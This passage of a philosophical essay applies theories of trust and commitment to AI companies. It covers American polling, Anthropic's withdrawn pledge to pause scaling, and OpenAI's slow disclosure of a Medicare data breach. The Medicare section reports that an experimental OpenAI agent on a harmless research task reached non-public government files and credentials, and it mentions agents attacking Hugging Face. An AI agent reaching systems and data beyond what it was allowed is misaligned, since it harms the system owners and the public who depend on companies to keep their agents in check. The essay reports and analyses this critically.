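- The third asked whether they trusted an AI's creators to keep every version of it under control, including versions that do not exist yet. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) gives the share who did as 27%.

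The researchers meant the second question to measure benevolence and the third to measure competence. The second would probably separate the insurer from the woman, since he thinks the company is honest only because honesty is profitable. But the question sets a higher standard than good will requires. Baier's shopkeeper wants his customers to come to no harm, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profits, and she counts that as good will, if perhaps a minimal kind. Someone who saw AI companies the same way would have to answer "no". A respondent might also answer "yes" because a disaster would ruin the company, which has nothing to do with good will.

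Bullock and colleagues then averaged the three answers into a single score, counting "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7 on the last two questions. Suppose one person thinks the companies mean well but cannot control what they build, and another thinks they are in full control but care only about money. If both give companies a 4 on the first question, both score 4 overall. On Baier's account these are very different attitudes. The first person resembles the boy in the swimming pool, who had good reason to go on trusting his father's intentions. The average is still useful for the study's purpose of predicting support for regulation, and people's answers to the three questions tended to correlate.

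The study also found that people who trusted the companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. A one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with a decrease of 0.27 standard deviations in support for a slowdown, or 0.14 after controlling for how dangerous people thought AI was. Baier's account would lead us to expect this, since trusting someone means giving up some vigilance. But anyone who expected the companies to behave well, for whatever reason, would also see less need to slow them down, so the insurer might oppose a slowdown as firmly as the woman.

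CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a more recent YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, conducted between 13 and 15 May 2026, which offered several possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks easier. Since majorities chose each of these reasons, some people must have attributed both selfish and public-spirited motives to the same companies. This view is more complicated than "trust" or "distrust", and perhaps more accurate. But what people think about why companies promote AI doesn't necessarily show what they think the companies would do with an embarrassing test result.

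### A question that could tell trust from reliance

A better survey question would ask both what people do with a company's assurance and why. It might run as follows.

*When an AI company says that a new system is safe enough to release, which of these comes closest to your view?*

1. *I accept what it says, because I think it would tell the truth even if nobody could catch it lying.*
2. *I accept what it says, because I think it would be caught if it lied.*
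3. *I can't tell whether to believe it, but I carry on as normal.*
4. *I doubt what it says, but there is little I can do about it.*
5. *I have never thought about it.*

The woman would choose the first answer and the insurer the second. The first answer rules out fear of exposure, leaving only motives that could support trust. It does not separate concern for the public from professional integrity, but philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters, and a pollster does not need to settle the question. The other answers distinguish people whom existing surveys tend to group together under "not much".

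Asking people how they would feel if the company turned out to have lied would not show whether they trusted it. Trust makes betrayal possible, but almost anyone would be angry at a lie that put them in danger, including people who had never believed the company. Their anger would show that they thought the company owed them the truth, whether or not they had counted on getting it.

The draft question also has weaknesses. People often have more than one reason for believing a company, and Baier thought trust usually comes mixed with other kinds of reliance. Someone might accept an assurance partly because she thinks the scientists are honest and partly because she thinks journalists are watching. People are also not very good at reporting their reasons. A careful pollster would try the question on a small group first and ask them to explain their answers.

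### Depending on companies one does not trust

Americans use AI products despite low confidence in the companies that make them. The Next Web reports that 49% of adults use AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. If that figure and the 59% with little or no confidence in the companies describe the same population at the same time, at least 8% of adults are in both groups, because the two figures add up to 108%. The overlap is probably much larger.

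This fits Baier's account of trust. In her example, customers keep buying food from a shop where food has been poisoned, but now "with suspicion and anxiety". She also thought that people seldom notice a form of trust until it is gone, much as they notice air only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

Buying food or using a chatbot is at least partly a choice. A user who loses faith in a company can cancel her subscription, and 51% of adults do not use chatbots. Most of these adults said they weren't interested. But non-users cannot opt out of the risks that system cards mainly cover. If a model helped someone make and release a dangerous virus, a person who had never used a chatbot would be as likely to catch it as anyone else.

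Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, described this position in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The article covers an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Theusch worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. About the fear of machines killing people, as in the film *Terminator*, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

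Theusch's vulnerability is imposed, since nobody asked him whether he was willing to run the risk. Baier's definition of trust requires accepted vulnerability, but a person can accept vulnerability that was imposed on him. A baby does not choose to be in its parents' power, yet Baier treats its trust in them as the starting point from which other trust develops. Acceptance in her sense means leaving oneself in another's power without expecting harm, which does not require consent. Theusch could therefore trust the developers without having been given a choice, if he were confident that they would look after people like him, but he sounds more resigned than trusting.

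Dependence alone does not produce that confidence. Baier observes that religious believers who think they are wholly in God's hands sometimes curse God or despair. Similarly, people at the mercy of a few AI companies may conclude that worrying is pointless, yet trust the companies no more than before.

People can rely on a company's risk assessments without trusting the company if they expect somebody to catch and punish it for lying. Many Americans seem to doubt that AI has effective oversight of this kind. According to The Next Web, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, more than had little or no confidence in the companies. In the May CBS News survey, two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. People with these doubts have little basis even for reliance without trust.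 They may still want the oversight. About 8 in 10 respondents to the October survey said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

People in this position may behave just like people who trust. Baier describes people who live in a systematically unjust or coercive set of relationships and cannot get what they care about away from the powerful. They usually have to leave it exposed and "act as if they trusted, although they feel proper distrust", and they may need courage to show that distrust openly.

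The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Baier has in mind people whose interests those in power systematically oppose, and she thought total opposition of interests was rare. A developer's employees would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and the public stands to gain if the technology cures diseases. An American also takes no great risk by criticising an AI company. But Baier's case shows that behaviour can be a poor guide to attitude. A company therefore can't infer that the public trusts it from its hundreds of millions of users or from most people's calm about new models.

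### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

That conclusion looks more reasonable on a rival account. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists in relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A person who trusts the ground in this sense walks across it thinking about other things. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she checks each spot before stepping on it. She may have to rely on the mud because there is no other way across, but she doesn't trust it.

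Nguyen thinks this kind of trust involves no belief about good will, so people can have it towards ropes, calendars and their own memories. He argues that people with limited time and attention need it, because nobody could get through a day while questioning everything they relied on. They can still feel betrayed when something they trust in this way fails. The walker on the muddy field is only glumly disappointed when it gives way, whereas someone who had stopped thinking about the ground is shocked. Nguyen treats this as one form of trust alongside the kind directed at people, and he accepts that nobody can morally criticise the ground.

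If Nguyen is right, far more people may trust AI developers than the surveys suggest. A man who has never heard of a system card may not think about whether the latest model could help someone make a weapon, just as he doesn't think about who inspected the bridge he drives over. He relies on somebody having dealt with the problem, and the people best placed to deal with it work for the developer. He may never have formed an opinion about their motives. Baier allows for unconscious trust, so he might still trust them on her first definition, but it would be hard to say what confidence he had in their good will. On Nguyen's account, not thinking about it is enough for his reliance to count as trust.

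Surveys detect such trust poorly because being asked about it gives people a reason to start questioning. The man might tell a pollster that he trusts AI companies "not much" and then not think about them again for a month. He could still trust them under Nguyen's theory, which defines trust as a general disposition not to question something and allows it to survive moments when the person does question it. Whether people look for a second opinion before acting on a company's assurance would therefore be better evidence of trust than their survey answers.

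There is some reason to doubt that many people were still in this state by the autumn of 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for stronger safety standards. Anyone who has heard a company warn about its own industry has at least been told that there may be a danger. But people can follow a news story without changing how they live, and most people who read about a danger soon go back to thinking about other things.

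It is also unclear whether the man relies on the company at all or just doesn't think about it. Nguyen's walker puts her weight on the ground with every step. A person who has never considered the risk from AI does nothing comparable, though he does make plans, such as saving for retirement, that assume no catastrophe will happen. This seems a weaker kind of reliance. It becomes stronger if he hears that a developer has rated its model low-risk and stops worrying for that reason.

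### Wariness and distrust

A person can lack this untroubled state without feeling distrust. For example, someone with no view about the honesty of a particular plumber in a distant town neither trusts nor distrusts him. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz treats trust and distrust as contraries, meaning that a person cannot have both attitudes toward the same party on the same matter but can have neither. Baier credits the sociologist Niklas Luhmann with emphasizing the difference between distrust and the mere absence of trust, and admits that her own essay blurs it.

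Distrusting someone usually involves thinking badly of them. A person who distrusts a developer suspects that it is dishonest, careless or indifferent to what happens to her, and she is inclined to keep out of its power if she can. Someone who depends on the developer while watching it closely may or may not suspect any of this.

Suppose three people hear that a developer has rated a new model low-risk. All three act as if the rating were true, but follow the news in case it turns out to be false. The first thinks the company probably buried its worst results. She distrusts it and depends on it only because she has no alternative. The second has noticed that the company admits its mistakes but also makes money from every release, and he has suspended judgement about it. The third, an insurer, has concluded that the rating is honest and thinks no worse of the company for having commercial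 reasons to be honest, yet he neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Wary dependence is therefore a behavior, compatible with any of these attitudes. Nguyen would classify the cases differently. He says a walker who keeps testing the ground distrusts it, and by that standard all three people distrust the company, whatever they think of its character. This standard suits the ground better than it suits people. A bank's auditor examines its accounts every year without suspecting anyone of theft, and the staff would be right to object if she said she distrusted them.

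The surveys do not show how many people fall into each group. The 41% who told Gallup in 2025 that they trusted businesses "not much" could include all three. Outright distrust is probably more common among the 28% who said "not at all", though some of them may only have meant that they lacked trust. In the 2023 survey, the 29% who were "not sure" whether developers put safety before profits seem to be suspending judgement, but an unknown number had probably never considered the question. The belief that AI companies want more power for themselves is the best evidence that distrust is common, because it concerns their motives. But many people who hold it also think these companies want to cure diseases.

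How a company could earn trust depends on whether a person distrusts it or is undecided. A person who thinks a developer lies will discount its next reassurance, and may even take it as another sign that something is wrong. An undecided person could still learn from the company's conduct, particularly if it made a definite promise and kept it when doing so was expensive.

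## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Between September 2023 and February 2026, Anthropic told the public that it would stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. Keeping this pledge might one day have required a large sacrifice, which could have given an undecided public evidence of Anthropic's character. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to make one. Whether it betrayed the people who had counted on the pledge or only disappointed them depends on what kind of statement the pledge was.

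### The old wording and the new

Anthropic made the pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. In the first version, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back their release, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces the passage. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a less direct sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training in those circumstances. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing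 catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic had always left itself ways out of the promise. It could amend the policy, and version 2 included a clause, which thezvi also quotes, under which it "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

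Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In this version, Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the most demanding safeguards in the industry recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can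 make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These duties leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build such a model, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, seems to think the industry is already in roughly this position. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

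| Version | When Anthropic undertook to pause or delay | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Amending the policy |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards against catastrophic harm | Amending the policy; a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it has a clear lead, or when every close competitor has strong safeguards | Amending the policy; losing its lead; a competitor with weak safeguards |
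| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, though it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1 clarified the company's freedom to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to pause, so this gave the public nothing new to hold Anthropic to. The sentence about strongly considering a pause, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), goes a little further. But an outsider who saw Anthropic carry on could not tell how strongly it had considered stopping.

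### Why Anthropic changed course

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, which it thought were more serious together. One was that its thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

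Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies to the danger, but it could hardly alert them if nobody could tell whether the threshold had been crossed. Politics in the United States had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The most capable models needed some safeguards that one company probably could not put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

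Anthropic also argues that a company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race could use it to justify staying in. thezvi worries that the behaviour of competitors will become an excuse for going ahead "essentially no matter how risky it is". He also complains that Anthropic's leaders blamed a lack of political will when they had done too little to create that will. Anthropic can answer that it has long argued for regulation, but critics such as thezvi wanted its leaders to call for a pause, or at least to say loudly how bad it was that they couldn't promise one.

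Karnofsky adds a reason that bears on the reliability of system cards. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at enormous cost. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted it gone. If he is right, the pledge meant to make Anthropic safer also gave it a motive to understate the risk.

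### Trust as reliance on a commitment

Much of the dispute over version 3.0 has been about whether Anthropic was ever really committed to pausing, so Katherine Hawley's account of trust is more useful here than Baier's. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Hawley proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it, typically because one expects them to fail.

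Hawley uses "commitment" very broadly. People take on commitments by promising, but also through their jobs, their friendships and the customs they live by. A commitment can be trivial or unspoken, and the person who has it may not want it. A doctor has commitments to her patients even on days when she doesn't feel committed to them.

In one of Hawley's examples, a colleague always brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities. You get into the habit of eating what she leaves. If she eats it all one day, you will go hungry, but you would be wrong to feel betrayed, and she would have nothing to apologise for. You relied on her without trusting her, because she had no commitment to feed you.

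The example also suggests why people sometimes resent being trusted. The colleague may be happy to share her lunch, but if you told her that you trusted her to bring it, you would be treating her as bound to do something she had never taken on, and she could reasonably object. Karnofsky objects in much the same way. He always regarded the original policy as a first draft, and it frustrated him that people read it as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", so that it could not change course later. However, he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. The colleague, too, would have less reason to object if she had made a public, written commitment to bring lunch.

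Since motive doesn't matter on this account, even the insurer who counts only on Anthropic's fear of exposure could be said to trust the company, provided he thinks it has a commitment to tell the truth. Those who find this hard to accept will want to add a requirement about motive to the account.

Jonathan Tallant has also argued from counterexamples that the definition needs repair, and it is easy to construct cases that challenge it. Suppose a rich woman lends a friend £20 and makes no plans that depend on getting it back. She believes that he has a commitment to repay her, but she isn't relying on him to meet it. Read literally, the definition implies that she distrusts him, even if she has never doubted that he will pay. The obvious remedy is to say that distrust requires expecting the other person to fail to meet the commitment.

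Who the commitment is owed to also seems to matter. A manufacturer might contract to deliver chips to Anthropic in March, and a rival developer might time its own launch around the delivery. The rival believes the manufacturer has made a commitment and relies on the manufacturer to keep it. But if the chips arrive late, the manufacturer has let down Anthropic, not the rival. A better definition would probably require the commitment to be owed to the truster, or at least made partly for the truster's sake.

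The pause pledge looks better on this point than the chip contract does. Anthropic made it in public, called it a public commitment, and directed it at dangers that fall mainly on people outside the company. If it was a commitment at all, the public was the natural party to hold it. (Hawley's doubts about trusting groups are a separate matter, since a company can clearly make commitments.)

### Forecast, policy or promise

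Someone who says "I will be at the station at six" may be predicting where she will be, telling you her current plan, or promising to meet you. She is answerable for different things in each case.

When a speaker makes a **forecast**, she tells people what she expects to happen. She ought to be sincere and reasonably careful, but if she turns out to be wrong, she has only made a mistake. When she states a **policy**, she tells people what rule she is following now. Her statement is true as long as she is following the rule. She may change the rule later, but she would mislead people if she changed it secretly. When she makes a **promise**, she gives the other person a claim on her. She can't cancel it by changing her mind, because only the person she promised can release her.

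Some of what Anthropic's staff now say suggests that the pledge was a forecast. The researcher Sam Bowman, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point", which is how people explain a failed prediction. But a pause would be Anthropic's own decision, which makes it an odd thing to forecast. A company that predicts its own decisions is telling people what it intends.

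The document's title supports the second reading, since companies often change their policies. Anthropic has always described this one as a living document, and had amended it three times before February 2026. One amendment took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats that the new security standard had to withstand. Anthropic said that so few employees could do this that the risk hardly changed. A reader who followed these revisions would have learned that the terms could change.

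Anthropic's wording and the way its staff talked about the policy both suggest that it was a promise. People don't usually say "We commit to pause" when they describe a provisional rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the original policy as committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

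Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas thinks critics have taken the exchange out of context. But Thomas concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now holds. He says this showed poor judgement and that he was among those who acted poorly.

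The pledge could also be read as a conditional intention to pause unless competitors pressed ahead. The clause about rivals supports this reading, but it doesn't quite fit what happened. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 without invoking the clause, before any rival had met its condition. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, but decided against it because he thought the old requirements were already distorting the company's work.

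If a man says he will help you move house unless he decides not to, he has promised you nothing. Anthropic also reserved the right to change its policy, but its reservation was more restrictive because any change had to go through its board. Version 3.0 also requires the company to publish any new version by the day it takes effect. A commitment that can be amended only in this way requires the company either to pause when the policy says so or to change the policy openly first.

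Anthropic kept that narrower commitment. It rewrote the policy openly, and it judged that it had not yet reached a point where it had to pause. People who expected a pause got much less than they had hoped for, but anyone who had read the exact terms knew this could happen. However, almost nobody relies on exact terms, and people are even less likely to do so when the company's own employees describe those terms as a mast.

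### A legislator who waited

Suppose that in June 2025 a state legislator has drafted a bill requiring AI developers to stop training when their safeguards are inadequate. She reads Anthropic's "public commitment", decides that her bill can wait until 2027, and works on a housing bill instead. Anthropic withdraws the pledge in February 2026, too late for her to introduce the bill that year.

Her original decision may have been equally wise whether the pledge was a forecast or a promise, because her planning depended on how likely Anthropic was to pause, and a good forecast can be as reliable as a promise. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would build a model before 2027 that called for a pause. Without the pledge, she would have given Anthropic a 30% chance of pausing in that case, so the risk that it would carry on when it should have stopped would have been 7%. With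 the pledge, she gave it an 80% chance, and the risk fell to 2%.

The difference appears once the pledge is withdrawn. If the pledge was a forecast, she relied on a prediction that turned out to be wrong. She can think less of Anthropic's foresight and ask whether it still believed the prediction when she read it. That question is awkward because Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could read early discussion of it that January, yet Anthropic was still calling the policy a public commitment in May. But these discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and thezvi reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before it came out.

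If the pledge was a policy, she could expect Anthropic to follow it while it lasted and to tell her when it changed. Anthropic did tell her, but only on the day the change took effect, when her colleagues' calendar was already full. How much warning a company owes people who rely on it is a separate question.

If the commitment to pause was a promise to the public, the legislator has a stronger complaint. Anthropic may have had good reason to break it, as a doctor may have good reason to miss lunch with a friend to treat a patient. But the doctor still owes her friend an explanation and an apology, because he had a claim on her time. Anthropic would likewise owe the legislator more than evidence that its new policy was better, and she would be entitled to resent the company if it treated its promise to her as just another policy to improve.

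Anthropic could reply that she misused the pledge. According to Thomas, the aim of such commitments was to make regulation more likely by showing that they worked in practice, not to replace it. Her bill would also have bound OpenAI and Google, which even a perfectly reliable promise from Anthropic could not do, so she would have been unwise to put it off because of that promise.

But the reply isn't a complete defence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to argue for a voluntary approach when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. Thomas disputes that this was their purpose and asks how the commitments made regulation less likely. On Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the company's advocates encouraged the legislator to act as she did, whereas on Thomas's she drew her own conclusion, like the colleague who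 stopped bringing his own lunch.

### Was there anything to trust?

Anthropic's defenders can say that it treated people who had relied on the pledge with some respect. It announced the change and explained its reasons before the old policy required a pause. It could instead have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, an option it mentions and rejects in its announcement. The legislator might never have noticed such a change. Instead, she learned that the company did not think it could keep the risks low by itself, which is an excellent reason to revive her bill. Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, thanks it for announcing the change in advance.

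For Ó hÉigeartaigh, though, the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Anthropic kept the pledge while the safeguards were manageable and withdrew it when they threatened to become ruinous. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy. On Hawley's account, he is right not to feel betrayed. He may well have thought that Anthropic had a commitment, but he didn't rely on the company to meet it. On that account he distrusted Anthropic, and the outcome proved him right.

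The pledge did have some value. Karnofsky believes it led Anthropic to protect its models much better against certain attempts to get help with weapons than it otherwise would have. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to neglect the work. Relying on Anthropic to build those particular safeguards would have worked out quite well. But this shows that the pledge influenced the company when keeping it required a moderate sacrifice, and the public needed to know what would happen when the sacrifice was extreme.

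Both sides largely agree that the original pledge was a mistake. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for breaking its word. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had known how people would treat later changes. Hawley argues in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) that a trustworthy person avoids leaving commitments unfulfilled, which takes care in making them as well as diligence in keeping them. By this standard, Anthropic's more serious failure came in 2023, when it called the pledge a commitment without being prepared to keep it whatever the consequences, and in the years when its staff let people believe the stronger version.

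By the same standard, a company can become more trustworthy by committing itself to less, and it could avoid distrust altogether by committing itself to nothing. Habryka argues that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do what its policy describes. If the public read the policy that way, it could no longer distrust Anthropic, in Hawley's sense, over most decisions about pausing, because Anthropic would have no commitment to break, but nobody would be any safer. A company that builds dangerous technology may also have some commitments simply because of what it does, as a doctor has, and be unable to remove them by editing a document.

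People can lose faith in Anthropic's promises without losing faith in its risk assessments. A promise to pause concerns what the company will do in circumstances it can't foresee, while a system card reports what it has already found. A company might be bad at keeping such promises and still report its findings scrupulously. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure on its staff, withdrawing the pledge may even have made the assessments more honest, because Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. But because work could continue, the admission would do less to protect the people who read it.

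## OpenAI's late report of the Medicare breach

A system card describes what a company found when it looked for risks. The public also depends on companies to report accidents that nobody else may notice. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, reached non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australians first heard of it on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it during a visit to New York. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

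The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was harmless. It was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions and was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's later statement. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's conduct after it found out about the breach is harder to excuse.

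### Who knew, and when

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the sequence of events from them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches the non-public files (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
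| 1 September | OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, meets Marles in person, and the breach does not come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
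| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, tells a parliamentary hearing that the response "was not good enough" |

OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell anyone in Australia about the breach. For about eight of those weeks, the company didn't know about it. It found the breach only because it reviewed billions of agent runs after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI could probably have hidden the breach by doing nothing, so reporting it counts in the company's favour. But this also shows how completely Australians depended on OpenAI to tell them.

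The other four weeks are harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", and Kwon told the hearing much the same. That explanation is weakened by an error in the email Services Australia had waited a month to receive. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning login details or keys, but OpenAI's statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia needed to know this quickly, because a stolen credential stays useful until its owner changes it.

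OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. OpenAI called the incident a "security vulnerability", recommended that the agency look into it, and signed off with "Best". TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* points out that an inbox meant for the public was an odd choice for a company reporting what its own model had done. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

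Australian officials were slow too. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Government staff then worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach before they were ready. So the government was responsible for days, though not weeks, of the public's wait.

### Resentment and the participant stance

Albanese said he had told Altman of his "disappointment" at the delay. In the philosophers' sense of the word, people can be disappointed by a stopped clock without blaming it. But Albanese also blamed OpenAI, calling the way it had notified the government "unacceptable".

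P. F. Strawson called responses of this kind reactive attitudes in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. He thought that resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the like are "reactions to the quality of others' wills towards us". If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or because he didn't care that your hand was there, but you resent him only in the second case. An excuse works by showing that the injury did not express ill will or indifference.

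Strawson contrasted this with an objective attitude, in which we see someone as something to manage, treat or guard against. People take this attitude to a man who is delusional, and to machines all the time. An engineer who finds that an agent has strayed into a government server will want to know why and how to stop it, but she doesn't need to resent the agent.

Richard Holton used Strawson's distinction to define trust in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994). He calls the outlook in which people are open to reactive attitudes the participant stance. To trust someone, he argues, is to take that stance towards one's reliance on them, which makes one ready to feel betrayed. In one of his examples, a blindfolded student in a drama class lets herself fall and relies on her classmates to catch her. She can decide to trust them even if she isn't sure they will, and she would take it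 personally if they stepped aside.

Holton's account makes it hard to say that most Australians were betrayed. Take a woman in Melbourne who had no idea that AI companies run agents on live websites during training. She can't have been relying on OpenAI to report what those agents did, so no trust of hers was broken. She may still be furious when she hears about the delay, and she may be right to be. If a driver scrapes a parked car and leaves without a note, he has wronged its owner, who had never relied on him for anything. Like the car's owner, the woman seems to have been wronged without being betrayed, and she is entitled to feel resentment rather than just disappointment.

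The public may have had little trust to betray. A JWS Research survey in August, before the news broke, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The question was about AI in general, so the result is only weak evidence about any one company.

Marles has a better claim to have been betrayed. On 1 September he met Altman, the head of OpenAI. The company's agent had accessed his government's files, and its security team had known for nearly three weeks. A minister in that position can reasonably count on being told. If Altman knew and said nothing, Marles has a personal grievance against him. If Altman's staff had not told him, he hid nothing, and Marles has a complaint only against OpenAI itself.

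### Hawley's doubts about trusting groups

Katherine Hawley did not think that such a complaint could be a complaint of betrayal. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017) she argued that the distinction between trust and reliance is useful for individuals but that we lose little by dropping it for groups. In her view, we trust or distrust the people inside an organisation but merely rely on the organisation itself. She had two main doubts about extending the distinction to organisations, one about what they say and the other about resentment.

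On Richard Moran's account of testimony, you can take a friend's word for something, instead of treating her remark as one more piece of evidence, because she chooses her words and stands behind them. Hawley, who was considering this account, thought that organisations don't speak in this way. She said their statements come about "via the functioning of internal mechanisms", and compared them to "a reading provided by a complex machine". If the reading is wrong, we can blame the people who designed or maintained the machine, but none of them asserted what it displayed.

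OpenAI's email fits this description closely. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying an investigation by Guardian Australia, says the company's legal and security teams used AI to generate parts of the text, including some of the word choices, and that people reviewed and sent the final version. Kwon, the executive answering for the email at the hearing, had not known how the company produced it. He said he didn't think AI had drafted it, though he offered to check.

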